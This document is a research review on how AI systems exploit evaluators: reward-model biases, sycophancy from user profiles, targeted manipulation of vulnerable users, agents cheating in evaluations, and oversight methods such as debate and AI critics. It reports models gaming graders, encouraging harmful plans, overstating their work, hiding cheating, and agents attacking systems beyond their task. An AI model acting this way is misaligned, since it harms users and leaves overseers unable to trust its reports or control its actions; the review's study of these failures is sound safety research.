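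A likely explanation is that the agreement test used ordinary answers, whereas training pushes a policy towards unusual ones. Two judges can agree with the evaluator equally often on ordinary answers but rate an unusual one very differently. A judge that has learned how the evaluator reasons is more likely to rate it as the evaluator would, including when the evaluator is wrong. Wentworth similarly argued that high average accuracy can conceal large errors in particular regions. The explanation fits the weak correlations that Shang and colleagues found, but the experiment didn't test it directly.

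The study therefore supports the view that imitating an evaluator more closely can remove one kind of failure and expose another. The policies stopped exploiting errors peculiar to the judge and began exploiting weaknesses the judge shared with the evaluator. This is a practical danger wherever developers use one AI to train another and a third to check the result, because the same trick may work on both the trainer and the checker.

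The study by Liu and colleagues is much weaker evidence about human evaluators. A person who had asked for a story would see at once that the policy hadn't written one, which is how Liu and colleagues discovered the problem. If people had been the evaluators, a judge that imitated them closely would presumably have given such an answer a low score. Training might then have produced answers that fool people, or it might have produced good ones, and we can't tell which from this study. Unlike the experiment by Wen and colleagues, it also had no version trained on true correctness, because creative writing has no answer key.

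In RLHF with people, reward models usually learn from people's choices without seeing the reasons for them. Stiennon and colleagues proposed asking labellers to explain their choices, so that reward models could learn from the explanations. If the result for gpt-oss-120b also holds for people, explanations could do more to prevent crude exploits than many extra comparisons, but they might also teach the reward model which bad arguments people find persuasive.

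### Finding a reward model's biases before training

Developers can search for a reward model's errors before training a policy on it. *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, 2026) describes one way to do this. A language model looks at high-scoring and low-scoring answers and suggests features that the reward model might favor. Other models then rewrite answers to add or remove one feature while changing as little else as possible. The feature counts as a bias if the reward model gives the version with it a higher score but an AI judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, prefers the version without it. The method varies and retests the most promising suggestions in further rounds.

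Wang and colleagues applied this to Skywork-V2-8B, which was then top of a leading benchmark for reward models. The search produced 17 candidate biases, 10 of which held up on new prompts. The strangest was a preference for extra spaces between words. The search found it by accident after a typo in one answer led to the idea of misspellings, then repeated words, extra spacing and finally triple spaces.

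A more worrying bias appeared on questions about events that never happened. The search found that the reward model gave higher scores to answers with unsourced quotations from officials, so Wang and colleagues tested invented details in general. Adding them raised the score by about 2.5 points on average. Under the formula that converts scores to preferences, that increase implies a 92–93% chance that an evaluator would prefer the answer with the invented details. Claude chose that answer only about 16% of the time.

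Not every bias found this way will affect a policy. If a policy never puts three spaces between words, training may never reinforce the habit, even if the reward model favors it. Shang and colleagues' analysis also implies that errors on such improbable answers do little harm. The search can also miss biases, since it works best on features that appear in some sampled answers but not others. It found candidates in only 7 of the 20 topics that Wang and colleagues tried.

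The method mainly helps with the gap between judgement and score. It works by finding disagreements between the reward model and a judge, so it can't reveal a mistake they share. Using people as the judges wouldn't change this, because the search would then miss whatever fools people.

The invented events are a partial exception. Any specific detail about an event that never happened must be false, so those prompts came with a kind of answer key. If the people whose choices trained the reward model had also been impressed by invented evidence, as some of Wen and colleagues' evaluators were, the reward model's bias could be an accurate copy of a human mistake. Developers can find such mistakes before training only if they can check the evaluators' judgments against a source that is right when the evaluators are wrong, such as an answer key or an expert with enough time.

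## Whether knowing the individual evaluator increases flattery and manipulation

A chat assistant often knows something about the person it is answering. If a better model of the evaluator makes approval-seeking AI more dangerous, an assistant given this kind of information should flatter and mislead people more.

Knowing the individual evaluator often increases flattery and manipulation, but the reasons are hard to separate. Suppose an assistant reads that Ana is proud and dislikes criticism, then praises her weak business plan. It may be using accurate knowledge of Ana to choose the reply she will like. Or any personal material, even about somebody else, might make it more agreeable. Or the material may have made its tone warmer, and the agreement came with the warmth. Only the first explanation directly supports the claim that a more accurate model of the evaluator can make the AI more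 dangerous. Experimenters can test that explanation by swapping Ana's profile for a stranger's, and the others by adding unrelated text or by changing the tone but not the facts.

### Picking out the users who reward bad advice

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small safety-trained Llama model on ratings from simulated users, played by other language models. They used four settings:

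- In therapy conversations, users wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and rewarded encouragement.
- In booking conversations, the booking tool failed, but users couldn't see the failure.
- In advice conversations, users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking.
- In political conversations, the way users asked a question revealed their opinion.

When every user rewarded bad behaviour, the model learned it within a few rounds of training. It encouraged drug use, claimed that failed bookings had gone through, left out the risks of smoking and agreed with extreme political views.

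The therapy experiment also tested whether the model would target particular users. In this version, only some users rewarded harmful encouragement, and each user came with a short background description. The descriptions made these "gameable" users seem gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and the others seem independent. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the trained model encouraged their harmful plans and gave nearly everybody else proper advice. The targeting persisted when the descriptions no longer indicated gullibility, so the model could evidently learn from other differences between the groups.

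Accurate knowledge best explains why the model treated the two groups differently. Both groups came with personal descriptions, so personal context alone can't explain the difference, and a generally warmer tone would have affected both. But the original model almost always behaved well in these conversations, so the knowledge did no harm until training rewarded its use.

When vulnerable users are rare, an approval-seeking system may have no reason to give harmful advice until it can identify them accurately. Suppose 2% of users approve only of harmful advice and 98% approve only of good advice. A system that can't tell them apart should give everyone good advice, which wins approval 98% of the time. Harmful advice wins more approval only from users who are more likely than not to be in the 2%. If 90% of vulnerable users and 10% of the others have some trait, a user with that trait is still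 only about 16% likely to be vulnerable. If 98% of vulnerable users and 2% of the others have it, the chance is 50%, and with any more reliable trait, harmful advice would win more approval from the users who have it.

Williams and colleagues tried two safeguards. Mixing ordinary safety data into the training helped little, even at three-quarters of the data. Having another model remove harmful conversations from the training data helped in some settings, but in the booking task the deception took a different form. The assistant stopped lying about failed bookings and began to talk users out of travelling, for instance by questioning whether they wanted to visit New York in such weather.

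Standard benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity also failed to detect the problem. The model trained with 2% gameable users scored about the same as the original. A model that misbehaves only with certain people will look normal on test questions that don't seem to come from those people. Adding safety data even improved the benchmark scores of models that still gave harmful advice in the therapy conversations.

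These users were simulated, and the experimenters wrote the rules for their approval, so the results show what training on such feedback can produce, not how many real users would give it. Williams and colleagues also point out that a model usually has no information about the paid annotators who rate its answers, so it can exploit only weaknesses that annotators share. The risk is greater with ratings from users, such as those OpenAI added to its training before releasing the GPT-4o update it later withdrew, and with annotators who chat with the model before rating it.

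### Learning what a grader likes

Automated graders have no personal history to disclose and no feelings to hurt, so experiments with them can test the effect of knowing the evaluator with little interference from personal context or warmth.

In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues at Anthropic built a model that exploited the biases of reward models and concealed that it did so. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (2025), Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues repeated this with Llama 3.3 70B. They first trained it on synthetic documents describing 52 biases, such as biases toward film recommendations or needless decimal places. Then they trained it to prefer answers that exploited more of the biases, after removing every example to which any of five held-out biases applied.

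This second stage also increased exploitation of the held-out biases. The model had read about these biases but had never had a chance to be rewarded for exploiting them. So once training had rewarded the use of some knowledge about the grader, the model used other knowledge of the same kind without further reward. This effect appeared when the model learned from pairs of better and worse answers, but not when it imitated only the high-scoring answers.

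Sheshadri and colleagues set out to create such a model, and generated its training examples using instructions that encouraged the behaviour. Their result shows that the behaviour can generalise, but not how often ordinary training would produce it. OpenAI's o3 provides some evidence on that. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), by the team that had studied o3's broken promises, used the same method to test harmless preferences about coding style. Later snapshots followed the grader's preference more when the invented documents described a conflict between the grader and the user, OpenAI's leadership or an EU regulation. When the documents instead described a conflict between two of the other authorities, o3's preference between them stayed small.

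Training seems to have made o3 give more weight to the grader's wishes without making it more obliging to everyone. In another test, a snapshot from late in training was asked for a random odd number, but it answered 4 when a stray block of text indicated that a grader rewarded even numbers.

Both experiments changed what a model knew about its grader. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) came closer to varying how well a model predicts an audience. They trained two 8-billion-parameter models to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts for 20 simulated readers. One version of each model learned only from the messages that most readers preferred, while the other also learned to predict what each reader thought of the messages.

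Learning to predict readers' thoughts slightly raised the average win rate against the untrained model, from 53.3% to 54.0% for campaign statements and from 54.1% to 55.0% for social media posts, but barely changed it for sales pitches. The effect on harmful content was mixed. El and Zou measured five kinds, such as disinformation and misleading claims about products, in each of the two models. In the ten comparisons, the version that predicted readers' thoughts produced more harmful content six times, less three times and the same amount once.

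Both kinds of training usually made the models worse than before, so most of the harm came from rewarding approval and little from the added prediction. This is only weak evidence against the claim that better prediction makes things worse, because the small gain in approval suggests the models may not have learned much more about their readers. They also wrote one message for everybody, so they couldn't pick out the most gullible readers.

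### A user's own profile and a stranger's

Ordinary assistants may flatter a user they know something about even if nobody has trained them to exploit that user. In an MIT-led study, *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) had 38 US students use a chatbot for two weeks, with each student sending 90 messages on average. The researchers then gave five models ten personal dilemmas adapted from Reddit posts in which the community had judged the poster to be at fault. They counted a reply as sycophantic only if it didn't even hint that the user had done anything wrong.

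Each model answered with no context, with a student's past conversations, or with a short memory profile based on them. The last two columns show the estimated change in percentage points.

| Model | Sycophantic replies without context | Change with past conversations | Change with memory profile |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
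| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | No significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

Memory profiles had the largest effects in three models, although they contained less information than the conversations they were based on. The prompt that supplied the profile also included an instruction to personalise the answer, and Jain and colleagues suspect that this instruction mattered more than the information did.

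Conversations that contained nothing about the student raised sycophancy by 5 points in GPT 4.1 Mini, 9 in Gemini and 15 in Llama, which supports the explanation that the mere presence of context makes some models more agreeable. The students also rated how accurately Claude and GPT 4.1 Mini had inferred their personalities, and higher ratings weren't associated with significantly more sycophancy.

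The results differed for political explanations. The researchers asked Claude and GPT 4.1 Mini to explain one policy the US government could adopt on a topic such as immigration, and the students rated how closely the answer reflected their own views. Past conversations made no significant difference on average, but they did when the model had inferred the student's politics correctly. Answers from a model with a very accurate picture of the student's politics scored about a quarter to half a point higher on a four-point scale than answers from a model that made no inference.

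Here accurate knowledge of the user did lead a model to mirror them. But the model was asked for one policy out of many, and it could choose one the user would like without saying anything false, so the result is stronger evidence of personalisation than of deception.

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, swapped the profiles, which separated accurate knowledge from mere context more clearly. They wrote 3,298 messages for invented users and sent them to 14 models. They counted agreement as a fault only when the user's claim called for correction or caution.

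| What the model saw before the message | Change in inappropriate agreement, in points |
| --- | --- |
| The user's own profile | +7.0 |
| A different user's profile | Little change |
| A long conversation with this user or another, without a profile | +1.7 to +2.6 |
| A long technical conversation | −1.5 |
| The user's own profile, then a long technical conversation | +2.4 |

Giving a model the user's own profile increased inappropriate agreement in all 14 models, by between 0.3 points (Claude 4.6 Opus) and 21.4 points (GPT-4o Mini). A stranger's profile had almost no effect, so whether the profile matched the user mattered much more than whether there was one. But a stranger's conversation had a small effect, which suggests that social material in general also contributes.

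This is the best evidence that information about the right person increases sycophancy in ordinary models, but it doesn't show that the models were predicting what would please that person. Bhattacharjee and colleagues designed each message to draw agreement with a particular user, so only that user's profile fitted the message. If somebody makes a doubtful claim about nursing, a profile describing them as a nurse may make it more believable, regardless of what they want to hear.

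The two studies disagree about accuracy partly because they measured different things. Jain and colleagues compared how well models understood 38 real people from those people's conversations, and never gave a model the wrong person's profile. With so few people, they could easily have missed a modest effect.

### Notes that ask for kindness or rigour

Kaiqu Liang, who led the sales-assistant experiment, found that personal context can push a model's judgements either for or against the user, rather than simply making the model agreeable. In *The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues, 2026), five Claude models talked with a user in one session, wrote themselves a note, and read it in a later session before judging that user's work. Some users described a painful event, such as losing a pet, and asked for kindness. Others had suffered because somebody had let their errors through,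 and were frustrated at being reassured instead of corrected.

In one task, the models graded 1,000 solutions to mathematical olympiad problems, presented as the user's own work, on a four-step scale from "Incorrect" to "Correct". After notes about kindness, Opus 4.7 raised its grades for flawed proofs by 0.18 steps on average, equivalent to moving about 18 in every 100 proofs up one step. Opus 4.8 raised them by 0.11, and the other three models showed no such increase.

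Notes about kindness had larger effects elsewhere. Sonnet 5 preferred the user's weaker poem to a better one 84% of the time, up from 53%, and Sonnet 4.6 missed the error in 29% of incorrect maths solutions, up from 22%.

Notes about rigour made the models too harsh, and all five gave lower grades to strong proofs. Opus 4.7 claimed to find flaws in about 60% of sound arguments, compared with about 1% without a note. A user who wants rigour presumably doesn't want invented flaws, but the models followed what they had recorded about the user's wishes even when this made their judgements worse.

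A warmer tone can't fully explain the change in grading, because the model only had to return one of four grades. A request for kindness may still have affected its judgement by making it more supportive in general. But about 48% of the notes about kindness and 92% of those about rigour went further than what the user requested, by including an explicit rule for evaluating the user's work.

The models had therefore learned something true about the person and applied it too widely. Somebody who asks for comfort after losing a pet hasn't asked for lenient marking. A better model of that person would include this distinction, so these errors come from modeling the user too crudely.

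Other evidence links sycophancy more directly to warmth. Bhattacharjee and colleagues cite a 2026 paper in *Nature* by Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, which found that training language models to be warm can make them less accurate and more sycophantic. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also trained a small Llama model with an AI judge that rewarded values such as empathy and supportiveness. The model agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of cases on average, compared with 36.9% when the judge favoured the opposite values.

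The gap was largest for supportiveness, at 6 points. But the judge's instructions for that value favoured replies that "validate their views", so training rewarded agreement as well as warmth. The researchers had also chosen the 20 values because they seemed likely to favour sycophancy. Values picked at random moved the results in both directions.

### Where better knowledge of the user helps

An assistant's record of a user may be harmful because it leaves things out. Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026), in *Recalling Too Well*, simulated conversations in which a user expressed a misconception, then asked models a related question. GPT-5.2 switched from the right answer to the user's wrong one on 5.7% of moral questions when it could see the whole conversation, and on 41.2% when it saw only the notes that Mem0, a commercial memory system, had extracted from the conversation.

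The full conversation contained more information about the user and did far less damage. Mem0's notes tended to keep the user's belief and drop the assistant's reply to it. Bensal and colleagues replaced the notes with similarly compressed summaries that covered both sides of the conversation, and the rate fell from 41% to 13%. When the user had accepted a correction during the conversation, it fell from 42% to 7%. In these tests, a more complete record of what the user thought made the model more accurate.

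Memory also improved answers when the user was right. The user's correct beliefs, whether stored in memory or left in the conversation, led the model to fix 72–87% of its wrong answers to moral questions and 38–43% of its wrong answers to science questions.

Whether this outweighs the harm depends on how often users are right. Without notes, GPT-5.2 would answer about 948 of 1,000 moral questions correctly. Mem0's notes of mistaken beliefs would make it get about 390 of those wrong, while notes of correct beliefs would fix about 45 of its 52 errors. Users would have to be right about 90% of the time for the notes to help overall. On 1,000 science questions, notes of mistaken beliefs would add only about 22 errors and notes of correct beliefs would fix about 46, so users would need to be right only about a third of the time. These figures are rough because some answers change by chance whenever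 a model repeats a test.

Models follow a user's correct beliefs as well as mistaken ones, which suggests a fourth explanation, that they treat what a user believes as evidence. *MemSyco-Bench* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that adding a user's mistaken memory before a factual question reduced the accuracy of DeepSeek-V4-Flash from 56% to 40%. In one example, the user remembers learning at school that the Great Wall is visible from space. A model that repeats this may be trusting the user too much rather than trying to please. Xiang and colleagues argue that an assistant should use a user's memories for recommendations and other matters of taste, but that a user's fondness for a city is not evidence that it is a country's capital.

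A model may also flatter people because its assumptions about what they want are wrong. Cheng, Sieh and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy*, asked models to describe the person behind each message. In descriptions of people seeking personal advice, the most common two-word phrase was "seeking validation". The researchers then located these assumptions in the models' internal activity and reduced sycophancy by changing them, which is good evidence that the assumptions help cause it.

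They also found that people expect more objective answers from an AI than from another person asked the same question. A model trained on conversations between humans may not account for this, and correcting that error should make it more candid. But participants in the *Science* study rated endorsing replies more highly, so a system could correctly predict that people want objectivity and still learn from their ratings to give them endorsement.

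Personal information can also make advice safer. *When Seeing Overrides Knowing* (2026) tested eight models that answer questions about images. All eight scored higher on all five safety measures when given the user's background. Without it, they tended to give stock advice, such as telling the user to consult a professional. Some of this improvement comes from the test's design, since one of the five measures is how well the answer fits the user's circumstances.

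*Safe for Whom?* (2025) tested Claude Sonnet 4 on questions about health and money. For the most vulnerable users, the safety of its advice rose from 3 to almost 4 on a seven-point scale as their messages included more about their circumstances. By contrast, the model that Williams and colleagues trained used signs of vulnerability to decide whom to encourage in harmful plans.

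## Whether stronger models mislead more, and whether evaluators can keep up

A more capable model makes fewer mistakes, so there are fewer for an evaluator to miss. It also tends to understand people better, which could make the remaining mistakes harder to spot. Most experiments so far used small models or ones that developers have since replaced, so they can't settle which effect is larger.

### Sycophancy and model size

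Early evidence suggested that larger models flatter more. In *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022), Perez, Ringer and colleagues had a language model write introductions for invented users. Each introduction revealed the user's views on politics, philosophy or AI research and preceded a multiple-choice question on the same subject. Larger models sided with the user more often, and the largest, with 52 billion parameters, did so on more than 90% of the questions about philosophy and AI research.

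RLHF didn't explain the trend, but it didn't remove the sycophancy either. Models with no RLHF were about as sycophantic as models with a lot of it, perhaps because people who write to each other often share opinions and a model that predicts text learns this.

The trend depended on whose models researchers tested. The pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist put the same questions to OpenAI's models in *OpenAI API base models are not sycophantic, at any size* (2023). Models trained only to predict text showed little or no sycophancy at any size, while some models with further training were sycophantic.

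*Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2023) found that sycophancy increased with size in Google's PaLM models. Some of these models would reject an absurd sum, such as 1 + 1 = 956,446, but accept it if the user did. A little extra training on invented examples, in which the user's opinion had no bearing on whether a claim was true, reduced the problem. So a larger model may be better at working out what the user thinks, but training strongly influences whether it goes along with the user.

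Stronger models are still sycophantic. For *BrokenMath* (2025), Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev altered competition theorems to make them false and asked models to prove them. GPT-5 did best but still went along with the false theorem 29% of the time. More recently, Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen, released in November 2026, scored 17.0% for sycophancy on Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests run by an AI safety firm. The two tests are too different for the lower figure to count as progress.

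### Whether a stronger student copies its supervisor's mistakes

If people train a system that knows more than they do, it will sometimes know that one of their labels is wrong. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI studied this in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) by using a small model in place of the human supervisor. They trained the small model on correct answers, had it label new questions, and then trained a much larger model on those labels, including the mistakes. For comparison, they trained a separate copy of the large model on the correct answers.

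They measured how much of the difference in ability survived the poor supervision:

performance gap recovered = (student's accuracy − supervisor's accuracy) / (accuracy of the large model trained on correct answers − supervisor's accuracy)

Suppose the supervisor is right 60% of the time and the large model would reach 80% if trained on correct labels. If the large model is trained on the supervisor's labels instead and copies all its mistakes, it scores 60% and recovers none of the 20-point gap, while a score of 75% would recover three-quarters of it.

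On 22 language tasks, the students outperformed their supervisors. Larger students agreed with the supervisor's mistakes less often than smaller ones, although they had more capacity to learn those mistakes. When the difference in size was greatest, the typical student recovered about a quarter of the gap. This rose to nearly 80% when Burns and colleagues changed the training to let the student keep its own answer where it was confident.

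This is some of the best evidence for the optimists' view that a capable model will use its own understanding of a task rather than learn its teacher's errors. But the result was much weaker on the task closest to RLHF, in which reward models had to predict which ChatGPT replies people would prefer. Students usually recovered only about 10% of the gap on that task.

Burns and colleagues also saw a reason why the language tasks might be too easy. A small model's mistakes are rather arbitrary, so a student has trouble predicting them. Human mistakes may be easier to predict because they are common in the text that language models learn from. To test the extreme case, they added a sentence to every question stating the supervisor's label. Students then recovered almost none of the gap, even with the change that had worked well before.

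In that version, the student was given its supervisor's verdict in advance, so it could predict the supervisor perfectly, which favours a human simulator. No real system gets this information, so the experiment exaggerates the danger. Still, it suggests that copying depends on how easily the student can predict the supervisor, and more capable models can predict people more easily. The fall in copying among larger students may therefore not continue when the supervisor is human.

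In *Super(ficial)-alignment* (2024), Yang, Shen and colleagues later tested how strong models behave on questions their weak supervisors don't understand. They gave the strong models a second aim that conflicted with the supervisor's, such as being helpful when the supervisor was teaching harmlessness. The strong models tended to behave well on questions the supervisor understood and worse on those it didn't, and the difference grew with the gap in capability. Using a model of intermediate strength as a go-between helped somewhat. Because the researchers introduced the conflict themselves, their result only covers what happens once a conflict exists. In RLHF, the conflict could come from evaluators who reward something other than the truth.

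### Cheating on a task and misleading a person

Much of the newest evidence concerns agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks with tools such as a browser or a command line. Most of it counts how often agents cheat, meaning that they reach a goal by a route that the rules forbid or that defeats the purpose of the task. Cheating doesn't always mislead anyone, since an agent may look up the answer online against the rules and then admit it. An agent can also mislead its user without cheating, for example by doing the work honestly but claiming to have run tests it never ran.

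*Documented AI Agent Incidents*, by the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, lists 44 cases in which an agent clearly acted against its user's intention. METR separately scores how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task and what steps it took to avoid detection or conceal what it did. The agent did both in 25 of the cases. METR collected these incidents because something had gone wrong, so they show that the two behaviors often occur together but can't show how common either is.

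The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured cheating in its hacking tests, where an agent has to break into a simulated system to find a hidden string of characters. In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, another language model reviewed each agent's reasoning and actions for breaches of the rules. Every model tested tried to cheat in some runs, though nobody had prompted it to. The agents searched the internet for solutions, attacked systems that weren't part of the test, or probed the testing software to see if it would leak the answer.

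One test contained an error that made it impossible to solve. The agent tried to get into AISI's systems by writing a program and running it on an outside internet service, and the attempt set off a security alert. AISI reports that the attempt did no damage but could have succeeded against less secure systems.

AISI found no clear relationship between a model's capability and how often it tried to cheat. The rates ranged from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, according to *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026), an article in the Chinese outlet Zhidongxi. The rate for GPT-5.6 Sol, the newest of the three OpenAI models, fell between those of the two older ones. AISI concludes that the details of training, including alignment training, substantially affect cheating.

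Gray Swan's results from December 2026 vary much more. Its test covers ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios. These span 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*).

| Model | Share of runs in which the agent cheated |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
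| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Several of the strongest models are at the top of this table, among those that cheated least, so capability alone doesn't drive cheating. Claude Opus 5.5 also cheated less than its predecessor, Opus 5. Chance can't explain the difference between cheating rates of 0.8% and 62.8%, but the exact order means little because the uncertainty is large. The plausible range for Opus 5.5, for example, is 1.2% to 7.8%.

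Rates may also be low because models recognise the test and behave better in it, and stronger models could be better at recognising tests. The tracker's results don't rule this out, even though Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that models don't see them in training. Events outside such tests are also a reason for caution. According to Faisal, in July 2026 about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were meant to be isolated during a hacking benchmark exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board, looking for ways to deceive the benchmark's automatic scorer. Some of the agents escaped and attacked the AI company Hugging Face.

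Those agents were trying to fool a program. There is less evidence about agents misleading people, but they do often give a flattering account of their own work. URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, a summary of METR's report of that name, lists agents that did an easier version of a task, rationalised the change and overstated what they had accomplished. This happened on tasks where an agent can't easily measure its own progress. In one of Gray Swan's runs, an agent that was supposed to free up storage space deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using, then finished without filing a report.

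When AISI asked models about runs in which they had tried to cheat, the models didn't reliably admit it, and they described their actions as wrong less than half the time. Often they acknowledged the action but called it acceptable, which AISI thinks may sometimes be a genuine misunderstanding. Models also often cheated without mentioning it in their written reasoning, and sometimes they considered whether an action would be cheating and then went ahead.

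Evaluators therefore can't just ask agents whether they cheated. Even at a steady rate, cheating can become more dangerous if detection gets worse. If agents cheat in 10% of runs and reviewers catch 95% of the cheating, it goes unnoticed in one run out of 200. If the agents become subtler and reviewers catch only 80%, that rises to one in 50. AISI expects that stronger models may find methods that are harder to detect, and its figures count only the attempts its monitor caught.

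### Whether persuasive ability is a warning sign

A system would need to be persuasive to mislead its evaluators, and current models are very persuasive. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI was more persuasive than ordinary people, elite competitive debaters and professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm.

The 19 canvassers had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. In written conversations, they moved people's attitudes by 6.9 percentage points, and the AI moved them by 5.9 points more. In another study, the AI was nearly three times as effective as canvassers at persuading people to give real money to charity.

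None of this shows that models use their skill against evaluators. The AI in these studies was persuasive because its task was to persuade people. A model's aims and who would notice deception matter too, just as patients reasonably care more about a doctor's intentions and who would notice harm than about how much the doctor knows about poisons. People talking about a charity also have a different task from evaluators, who are looking for mistakes and may have tests or documents to check. A persuasive message can also be true and leave people better informed, as when a fundraiser accurately explains what a donation will pay for.

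*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, suggests that training a model to persuade also makes it less truthful, which matters for evaluators. In the study, 19 models discussed political issues with nearly 77,000 people in Britain. Further training raised persuasiveness by as much as 51%, and changes to the model's instructions by as much as 27%. Both mattered more than making the model larger or giving it personal information about the user. The most persuasive approach was to fill the conversation with factual claims, and the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make those claims less accurate.

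This resembles what happened to the invented evidence in Wen and colleagues' reading experiment, but here the training openly rewarded persuasion. It also counts against the simplest version of the worry about human models, since knowing the individual added little, while learning which kinds of argument work on people in general added a lot.

### Setting a second persuader against the first

An AI's knowledge of its evaluator is dangerous partly because no opponent has the same knowledge. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes having two AI systems argue for opposing answers before a human judge. Each is rewarded only for winning, so each has a reason to expose the other's false claims. The proposal works only if lying is harder than refuting a lie.

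This hope has a mathematical version. Suppose the judge can carry out only short calculations, whose length grows as a polynomial in the size of the question. With one adviser, the judge can settle the questions in the class NP, where a correct "yes" has a proof short enough to check. With two opponents who play perfectly, the judge can settle every question in PSPACE, a class that contains NP and is widely believed to be much larger. The second debater helps by choosing what to dispute. An argument may branch into billions of sub-claims, but if one debater always picks the weakest, the judge has to follow only one branch.

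Khan, Hughes and colleagues tested a simple form of debate in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). Judges chose between two answers to a question about a story they couldn't read. Two AI debaters who had read the story each argued for one of the answers. A tool marked which of their quotations appeared in the story, so judges could spot invented ones. In the comparison condition, the judge had a single AI adviser, which argued for the wrong answer half the time.

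| Judge | No adviser | One adviser | Two opposed debaters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| Human | 60% | 78% | 88% |

For human judges, adding an opponent cut the error rate from about 22% to 12%.

Khan and colleagues then made the AIs more persuasive. Among other methods, they generated several arguments at each turn and kept the one that another model rated most likely to convince the judge. AI judges became less accurate as a single adviser became more persuasive. When two AIs debated, greater persuasiveness made the judges more accurate, because the extra skill helped the debater with the right answer more than its opponent.

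The selecting model was in effect a model of the evaluator, and using it did harm in one arrangement and good in the other. This is unusually direct evidence that whether modelling the evaluator helps or harms depends on how developers use the model. But the set-up favoured debate, because one of the two answers was always correct, the debaters had a text that could settle the question, and the judge could trust the quotations.

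Results are less impressive where those conditions don't hold. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), Kenton, Siegel and colleagues also used AI judges, but on a wider range of tasks, including mathematics and programming. Debate beat a single adviser assigned a side at random on every task. It also beat letting the judge answer alone when the debaters had a text the judge lacked, but results on other tasks were mixed. Stronger debaters improved the judges' accuracy, but by less than in earlier work.

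People's existing beliefs might also limit how much debate helps them. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman, Issaka and colleagues had people with mainstream or sceptical views judge claims about COVID-19. Participants were about 10% more accurate with debate than with a single adviser, but the sceptics gained less than the others. So debate can help people who start out with the wrong belief, though perhaps less than it helps other people.

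The known weakness in the theory of debate is the obfuscated argument, which Barnes and Christiano described in 2020. A dishonest debater presents an argument with, say, a thousand steps, knowing that it must fail somewhere but not where. The honest debater can tell the judge that one of the steps is wrong but can't identify it either, and every step the judge looks at seems fine. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) proposes a version in which one side breaks the problem into pieces and the other assigns probabilities to them. It proves that the honest debater can win without vastly more computation than the dishonest one uses, provided that the argument doesn't depend on tiny changes in those probabilities. It is unknown whether the arguments that matter in practice meet this condition.

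How well oversight works depends on the gap in ability between the overseer and the system. In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), Engels, Baek and colleagues estimated the effect of this gap by giving models Elo ratings, as in chess, for their skill as overseers and as opponents. For a system 400 points stronger than its overseer, they estimated that oversight would succeed 51.7% of the time in a debate game, far more often than in the other games they tried. When the overseer had to find a backdoor in code, the estimate was only about 10%.

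### AI critics and automatic checks

A simpler way to help the evaluator is to add a critic, which reads an answer and points out what is wrong with it. For *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to review code, partly on programs to which people had deliberately added bugs. On mistakes that ChatGPT had made naturally, people preferred the model's reviews to paid human reviewers' 63% of the time. The model also caught more bugs than the human reviewers did.

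OpenAI's critic model also reported bugs that didn't exist. Teams of a person and a critic caught about as many real bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer false ones. Because OpenAI trained the critic on people's ratings of its reviews, the critic could have learned to describe problems that only sound serious. The inserted bugs partly protect against this, because somebody knows what a good review should find.

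The AI that reviewed the agents' runs for AISI is also a useful critic, but AISI combines it with people who read the transcripts. Relying on AI alone is riskier if the critic and the system it reviews have the same blind spots. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), by Goel, Strüber and colleagues, found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable, and that AI judges favour models similar to themselves. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, policies learned to write text that AI judges overrate, which is an extreme case of what this can lead to.

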